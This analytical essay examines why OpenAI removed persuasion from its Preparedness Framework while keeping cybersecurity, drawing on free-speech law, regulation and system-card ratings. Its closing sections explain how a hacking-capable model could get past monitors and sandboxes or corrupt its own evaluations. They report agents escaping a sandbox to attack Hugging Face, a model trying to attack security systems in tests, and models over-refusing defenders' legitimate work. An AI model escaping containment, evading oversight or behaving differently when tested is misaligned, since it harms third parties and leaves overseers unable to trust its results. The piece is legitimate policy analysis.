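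Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that recognising this is clearly better than letting a government decide what models may say. The free-speech group FIRE raises a similar concern about lawsuits. Its *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* describes two mushroom foragers who needed liver transplants after relying on a faulty field guide. The Ninth Circuit rejected their claim against the publisher, partly because it feared that liability would discourage authors from sharing knowledge. FIRE cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and warns that developers may respond by blocking whole subjects.

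A developer can't check every sentence a chatbot writes as a publisher can check a book, so the concern about blunt restrictions is reasonable. But a chatbot, unlike a field guide, can question a user for an hour and adjust its argument to the replies. FIRE itself accepts that a chatbot acting as a companion or an agent may need different treatment from one that supplies information.

Some judges have separated a product's design from its content. Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation* reports that in June 2026 a California court upheld a verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. The court found that the First Amendment did not bar liability for harm from design features. Mondaq's *The Pipe, Not The Posts* reports that in August a federal judge refused to suspend California's limits on addictive feeds for minors. The judge found that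 a feed built from a user's own preferences carries users' speech, not the platform's.

If other courts extend this approach to chatbots, a state might be able to regulate features that make users emotionally dependent. Classifying a good argument about immigration as a design defect would be much harder. The free-speech objection is therefore strongest for political persuasion, which OpenAI emphasised in 2023, and weaker for companion chatbots.

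OpenAI seems to have used the First Amendment in its own defence. *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* (Capriel, 2026) reports that a woman whose husband died in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University told a federal court in October that OpenAI can't use free speech as a defence. She says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the shooting. In late November, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the amended suits over the shooting, according to *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). This is poor evidence about the framework, because the case concerns help with violence and the argument came about eighteen months after OpenAI dropped persuasion.

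### The executive orders of 2025

In an order signed on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, President Trump accused the Biden administration of pressing social media companies to suppress speech under the guise of fighting misinformation. The order barred federal officials from unconstitutionally abridging citizens' speech and directed the attorney general to investigate the previous administration's conduct. Three days later, a second order called for AI systems free from ideological bias and "engineered social agendas".

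On 23 July, Trump applied the second idea to federal purchasing by telling agencies to buy only language models that are truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers who sell to these agencies may not deliberately build partisan judgements into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgements or can readily see them. In December, he told the Commerce Department to identify state laws that require models to alter truthful outputs.

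None of these orders required OpenAI to stop testing for persuasion. The January censorship order restricts officials, and the July order covers only what the government buys. The July order also came three months after the framework, so it could not have influenced it. Persuasion tests could even help a developer sell to the government, because measuring whether a model moves voters further in one political direction than the other would provide better evidence of neutrality than a promise.

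The January orders more plausibly had an indirect influence. OpenAI published its new framework twelve weeks after the first of them, when critics could easily have said that a persuasion threshold meant the company was deciding which political arguments were too convincing for the public. A hacking threshold was much less open to that criticism. But there is no published evidence that anyone at OpenAI reasoned this way.

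### The developer's freedom to refuse

The First Amendment binds governments, so a private developer such as OpenAI can refuse to produce campaign speeches or any other kind of text. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court recognised constitutional protection for social media companies' choices about what to publish and remove. If courts treat chatbots similarly, a developer's decision to hold back a persuasive model would also have some protection.

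A free-speech objection could have influenced OpenAI only through politics, its customers or the prospect of new laws. Political pressure is possible but undocumented. Customers could have mattered because advertisers and charities would dislike a model deliberately made to argue badly.

The prospect of new laws is a weaker explanation. Lawmakers have built on developers' frameworks, so OpenAI might have feared that a voluntary persuasion threshold would become compulsory. But a compulsory limit on persuasive power would probably face strict scrutiny in the United States, so OpenAI had less reason to fear one. The same obstacle may partly explain why California left persuasion off its list of catastrophic risks, although its lawmakers may simply have been thinking about deaths and property damage.

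OpenAI's own rules are the main evidence against the simple explanation that it removed persuasion from the framework to protect free speech. In the announcement of that change, OpenAI pointed to its limits on political campaigning, which stop customers from producing lawful political speech. Testing models for persuasion doesn't restrict anyone's speech, and making persuasion a Research Category wouldn't either. If OpenAI's main aim had been to protect political expression, relaxing the campaigning rules and keeping the tests would have made more sense.

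OpenAI may have preferred rules about purpose and targeting, like those in the Model Spec, because such rules don't restrict most ordinary argument. That would be a sensible reason to avoid a threshold based on persuasive power, but not to stop studying whether that power could cause severe harm.

### Security researchers and trusted access

Limits on hacking also get in the way of lawful work. A programmer may ask a model to find vulnerabilities in some code in order to repair them, but a thief could make the same request. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026) conceded that restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work". It also warned that the safeguards on GPT-5.3-Codex, the company's new coding model, might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI adjusted those safeguards.

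The complaints continued six months later, when Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. That is a real drawback, because a defender whose model refuses to examine a flaw may lose time to an attacker using a less restrictive model.

OpenAI kept its cyber thresholds and introduced trusted access, which lets people who verify their identity do security work that the ordinary safeguards might block. Researchers who need a more permissive model can apply to an invitation-only programme. They must still obey OpenAI's rules against stealing data, making or deploying malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

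OpenAI later added tiers for people who could authenticate themselves as defenders and reserved GPT-5.4-Cyber for the highest tier. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*, this model refuses legitimate security work less often than the standard version. OpenAI was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In August 2026 it gave a group of trusted partners GPT-5.6-Cyber, and The Hacker News (2026) describes two levels of access, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers general-purpose models with safeguards suited to authorised defensive work.

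Cyber limits also affect many lawful users, so the usefulness of persuasion does not by itself explain why OpenAI treated the two domains differently. But OpenAI's remedy for cyber, giving verified users access, would work badly for persuasion. A security professional can show who employs them and which systems they have permission to test. For persuasion, OpenAI would have to decide whose arguments deserved its most persuasive model. A health ministry could easily prove its identity, but so could a dictatorship's propaganda ministry, and a dissident might be unable to give a name safely. If a government ran the scheme, it would be licensing political writers, which raises the same objection as the licences for Bernstein's code. This is a better free-speech argument than the claim that most persuasion is harmless, because it identifies a remedy that OpenAI can offer security professionals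 but probably could not offer campaigners.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

The EU has restricted AI manipulation without limiting how persuasive AI systems may be. Since 2 February 2025, its AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and if that decision causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A separate ban covers systems that harmfully distort behaviour by exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. Companies that break either rule risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

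A chatbot that used accurate information to persuade parents to vaccinate their children, or that argued honestly for a tax cut, would not meet these conditions, however persuasive it was. A chatbot that invented a doctor's warning to frighten a patient out of cancer treatment probably would. The Act's preamble also states that common and legitimate commercial practices, including lawful advertising, are not in themselves harmful manipulation.

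The ban would be hard to enforce against political persuasion. A regulator would have to show that a voter would otherwise have chosen differently, which is as hard as proving that a covert campaign changed an election. It would also have to show significant harm, and voting for another party is not obviously a harm. A US court might still consider a similar law too broad, because Mendez rejected manipulative intent as a sufficient reason to restrict political falsehoods.

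But a developer that is only deciding what to test for does not need to meet a court's standards. The European ban had applied for ten weeks when OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. OpenAI could have used the Act's conditions to define a risk that excluded ordinary advertising and health campaigns. Google DeepMind did something similar five months later with its manipulation threshold.

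## The developer's own interests

OpenAI may have had self-interested reasons to treat hacking and persuasion differently. A high persuasion rating could have held up its releases, which would have given it a motive to drop the category before that happened. It would also have had a motive to keep cyber, because a model that can hack could attack OpenAI's own systems. There is little evidence that a persuasion rating was about to hold up a release, and much better evidence that OpenAI saw hacking as a danger to itself.

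### Ratings before the removal

Under the beta framework, OpenAI rated its major models in all four categories and published the results in system cards, its reports on each model's tests and safeguards.

| Model | System card | Persuasion | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2024 | Borderline medium | Low |
| o1 | 2024 | Medium | Low |
| o3-mini | 31 January 2025 | Medium | Low |
| Deep research | 25 February 2025 | Medium | Medium |
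| GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | Medium | Low |

A model's overall score was its highest rating in any category. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o scored low in every category except persuasion, so persuasion alone raised its overall score to medium. The higher score did not affect the release, because the beta framework allowed OpenAI to release models rated medium. Sherwood News used the heading "Medium is the new Low" for part of its article on the o1 card.

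Persuasion had the higher ratings, but cyber capability was rising faster. With 12 attempts at each challenge and no web access, deep research solved 55% of college-level hacking challenges and 47% of professional ones. Less than a month earlier, o3-mini had solved 21% at each level. Deep research was the first model that OpenAI rated medium for cyber.

The persuasion tests showed no such trend. In the comparison with Reddit users, deep research scored in the same range as earlier models. In the game where a model tries to make GPT-4o say a codeword, o3-mini succeeded 62% of the time, deep research 24% and GPT-4.5 72%.

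The results of the donation game were also unclear. In the GPT-4.5 card, OpenAI (2025) reported that GPT-4.5 obtained a payment in 57% of conversations, more than any other model, often by asking for $2 or $3. Deep research succeeded less often but collected more money overall. OpenAI rated GPT-4.5 medium even though it had the best results so far on these games.

Biology was much closer to a high rating. In the deep research card, OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices create known biological threats, which would warrant a high rating, and that it expected them to cross the threshold soon. If OpenAI had wanted to remove whichever category was about to restrict its releases, biology would have been the obvious choice. OpenAI kept it and, according to the company's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), was describing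 by June 2025 how it would strengthen safeguards as its models approached the threshold.

### What a high persuasion rating would have meant

Under the beta rule, OpenAI could not have released a model rated high for persuasion until safeguards had lowered the rating to medium, which might have been very difficult. In biology, safety training clearly lowered scores. GPT-4.5 scored up to 59% on one set of questions about creating a biological threat before that training. Afterwards, it refused to answer and scored 0%.

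In the persuasion tests, OpenAI did not plot separate results for models without safeguards, because its models did not refuse the tasks. It acknowledged that safeguards might lower a model's score in the donation game, but it had not demonstrated a way to bring a model rated high for persuasion back down to medium. It might have had to train the model to refuse many ordinary requests to write an argument, which would have annoyed many customers. This is the best argument that cost explains why persuasion was dropped, although no model had been rated high.

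OpenAI also had a less drastic way to avoid that problem, which was to change its rule on releasing high-risk models. It did so in the same document that removed persuasion. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing such models with appropriate safeguards. OpenAI wrote in its change log that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability", so a High rating would no longer have meant making the model less persuasive.

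Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI may also lower its safeguards in an area if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability in that area and weaker safeguards. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. This clause covers every Tracked Category, so if persuasion had remained one, OpenAI would have had some protection had a rival released a highly persuasive model first.

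The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that the framework is too weak to constrain OpenAI. If that is right, avoiding constraint was even less of a reason for OpenAI to remove persuasion.

The tests themselves were a smaller but more immediate burden. For the Reddit comparison, OpenAI collected about 3,000 judgements from human graders. According to the o3-mini card (OpenAI, 2025), the company ran two persuasion tests involving people on a nearly finished version of the model and assumed that the results still held for the final one. It ran all its other evaluations on the final model, apart from some attempts by outside testers to provoke unsafe answers. The GPT-4.5 card, published four weeks later, includes no persuasion tests with human graders, only the two automated games.

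OpenAI was therefore already doing less of the slow work before it dropped the persuasion category. It may well have wanted to avoid that work altogether, since it was releasing models more often. But making persuasion a Research Category would also have kept the work from delaying releases, because OpenAI does not have to test capabilities in those categories before every release.

### Deep research and the API

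In February 2025, concern about persuasion briefly seemed to have delayed a product. OpenAI had released deep research, an agent that searches the web and writes reports, in ChatGPT but not in its API. The API is the paid service that lets other companies build OpenAI's models into their own software. TechCrunch reported that OpenAI was keeping the model out of the API while it worked out how to assess persuasion risks.

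TechCrunch then updated the article. OpenAI said it had worded its paper incorrectly, and that its work on persuasion was unrelated to its decision about the API. It corrected the paper. The persuasion section of the card dated 25 February does not mention the API.

The correction is believable because OpenAI made o3-mini available in the API even though it had the same medium rating for persuasion.

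But the original wording also made some sense. In the card, OpenAI argued that deep research was poorly suited to mass persuasion because it was slow, used a lot of computing power and had low usage limits. A propagandist would probably prefer a cheaper, faster tool with shorter output. But usage limits are set for the product rather than the model, and an API is designed for automated use. A company worried about mass persuasion would therefore have had a reason to be more careful with the API than with ChatGPT.

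The Decoder's *OpenAI expands API access to deep research models* reports that OpenAI later added deep research versions of o3 and o4-mini to the API. By then, OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework. This sequence fits the cost explanation but adds little support for it, because the old rule had not prohibited the release. Concern about persuasion delayed at most one product in one sales channel, and OpenAI denies that it did.

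In its February system cards for deep research and GPT-4.5, OpenAI said it was reconsidering how to assess persuasion. Its tests measured persuasive writing, whereas real campaigns also depended on personalising messages, distributing them widely and repeating them over time. It added that the influence operations it had detected often involved "repeated exposure or emotional reliance". This suggests that OpenAI was dissatisfied with its tests rather than afraid of the next result. But it had presented the review as a search for a better assessment, and seven weeks later it removed persuasion from its framework.

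### The cost of cyber in 2026

OpenAI kept cyber in its safety framework even after the category became burdensome. The cyber thresholds first affected a release in February 2026, when OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, and they affected GPT-6 Astra much more that summer.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| February | Treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber, its first model at that level |
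| 7 August | Said it could not rule out that Astra was Critical, and paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, with its largest planned run still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and announced limits on access to its most advanced hacking abilities |

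Reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trying tasks and being rewarded for success, is an important stage in training these models. OpenAI said its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might also slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including some long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. If the monitor flagged a task in the API, the task would end. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the limits would prevent some agencies and businesses from fixing weaknesses in their own systems.

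OpenAI's delay of its Astra model was probably an unusual sacrifice for an AI developer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called it possibly the first public case of a leading developer holding back a model specifically over cyber concerns. Not all competitors did the same. Anthropic claimed in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause.

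However, the cyber category did not cause all of these setbacks. OpenAI introduced the two-week pause after its agents broke into Hugging Face, and it would then have had to secure its research systems even without a cyber threshold. The threshold mainly explains the slower work on Astra, which the framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

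OpenAI also had some control over how much the threshold would disrupt its business. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model with Critical cyber capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI decides what is adequate, and in August it allowed work on Astra to continue where the new controls were in place. When it confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, it also announced that Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. The delay was expensive but lasted only weeks.

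By 2026, OpenAI could hardly have dropped cyber from its safety framework without a scandal, because its agents had just broken into another company and the White House was setting up tests of models' hacking abilities. Its willingness to accept the burdens of keeping cyber in 2026 is therefore only indirect evidence of its motives in April 2025.

In April 2025, OpenAI was already predicting that its models would soon be dangerous enough to need reliable safeguards, and their cyber scores had just risen sharply. It had good reason to expect that keeping cyber in its framework would restrict its releases, but it kept the category anyway. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI was removing rules to save money.

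### Commercial motives

A more general suspicion is that business interests influenced OpenAI's framework. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) calls the beta version "self-policed and self-defined" and warns that such interests could affect how OpenAI classifies its models. The criticism is fair for any company that grades its own products, but it applies equally to cyber and persuasion. A company that can influence its own grades also has less need to remove a category, because it can rate a troublesome model "medium" instead.

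Advertising would be a motive specific to persuasion. A company that earns money by influencing what people buy might not want a safety rule against models that are good at it. OpenAI did not mention revenue or advertising when it explained the removal, but a company with a commercial motive would be unlikely to disclose it there. Better evidence would be a product plan or internal message describing the persuasion category as an obstacle.

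The old rule would also have done little to hinder advertising. A medium rating allowed OpenAI to release a model that argued as well as a typical person, which is enough to recommend products. Advertising plans would have conflicted with the framework only if they depended on a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent".

OpenAI also kept some restrictions that turned away political campaigns willing to pay for help with persuasion. It had trained its reasoning models to refuse certain political persuasion tasks, and it investigated accounts suspected of influence operations or improper political activity. The February cards listed these measures as safeguards against persuasion risk, and two months later OpenAI cited much the same kinds of measures as its reason for not needing the persuasion category. Giving up this business is evidence against a desire to profit from political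 persuasion, though not necessarily against an interest in consumer advertising.

### Hacking as a threat to OpenAI's own controls

OpenAI's interest in its own security better explains why it kept offensive cyber in its framework. The framework requires different safeguards for each Tracked Category when a model reaches High capability.

| Tracked Category | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse before release | Safeguards against a misaligned model before large-scale internal use |
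|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | Yes | Yes | No |
| Cybersecurity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AI self-improvement | Yes | No | No |

Only cyber requires all three. A model that can help make a pathogen is dangerous mainly if somebody asks for that help, so OpenAI can reduce the risk by controlling who uses the model and which requests it answers. A model that can hack might cause damage inside OpenAI even without a malicious user.

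The danger comes from the way OpenAI controls its models. The framework lists five claims that OpenAI can use to argue that a misaligned model will not cause severe harm:

- the model cannot carry out the necessary tasks by itself;
- it reliably applies human values;
- it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm;
- people or other AI systems would detect and stop a harmful action;
- the system around the model does not give it the access it would need.

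The last two claims depend on software, such as monitors, permissions and the sandbox, a sealed-off environment in which the model runs. A model skilled at hacking may be able to get past all of these. If a model escaped the sandbox while OpenAI was testing its knowledge of biology, it might read the answers, alter the record of what it did or copy information to another machine. OpenAI could then no longer trust the result, even if the questions were sound. This is why OpenAI warned about losing track of every other risk.

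OpenAI is also explicit about its concern for its own systems at the Critical level, where its description of the risk mentions hacking "military or industrial systems, or OpenAI infrastructure".

A persuasive model could also threaten OpenAI's controls by talking an engineer into giving it more access or persuading a monitoring model to ignore something. OpenAI kept the parts of the old persuasion category that cover such risks in its Research Categories. It removed the part about changing the public's beliefs, and such changes would leave OpenAI's sandboxes and monitors intact. This division fits the self-protection explanation well.

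*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* would draw the line in much the same place. It supports the decision to drop persuasion, expressing some concern about manipulation and deception but less about models changing people's views, which had been OpenAI's focus.

The same commentary finds the requirement for safeguards against misaligned models less clear than it looks. OpenAI links the danger to hacking combined with long-range autonomy, so the safeguards may be required only for a model that has both. A model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in another Tracked Category might also need a report on misalignment, but OpenAI lists this only as a "potential response". Cyber is therefore the only category that clearly triggers these safeguards, though exactly when it does so is uncertain.

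Self-protection also can't explain every category OpenAI kept. OpenAI kept biology, which poses no comparable threat to its computers, because of the harm it could do to everyone else. It could have kept persuasion for the same reason if it had considered the harm severe enough. The company's own security was an additional reason to keep cyber, but it did not require OpenAI to remove anything.

### The Hugging Face incident

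In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the attack was part of an attempt to complete a task. No criminal had asked for it, and Hugging Face had nothing to do with the test.

Before the incident, OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on models in internal use and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored all training and other work in which models used tools. After the incident, OpenAI stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

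OpenAI says later tests showed that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the research environment was less well protected than the products. That supports the decision to require safeguards for internal use as well as for release, since a framework that covered only customer use would have missed the problem.

The incident is stronger evidence that models can escape their developer's controls than that they can disable those controls. The agents got out of a sandbox and attacked another company, but OpenAI has not said that they corrupted its tests for biology or any other risk. The incident happened fifteen months after OpenAI revised the framework, so it cannot have influenced the revision. But a sandbox did fail, and OpenAI had identified sandboxes as a weak point in April 2025.

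OpenAI used the incident to design a new test, which gave models very difficult tasks from the same hacking evaluation along with tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model running without its production safeguards, tried to reach those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra did so in none.

That is encouraging, but *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had warned a year earlier about this kind of evidence. A model that misbehaved only rarely, or only outside tests, could get a perfect score. OpenAI released Astra with monitors that can stop unauthorized actions, so it did not rely on the result alone.
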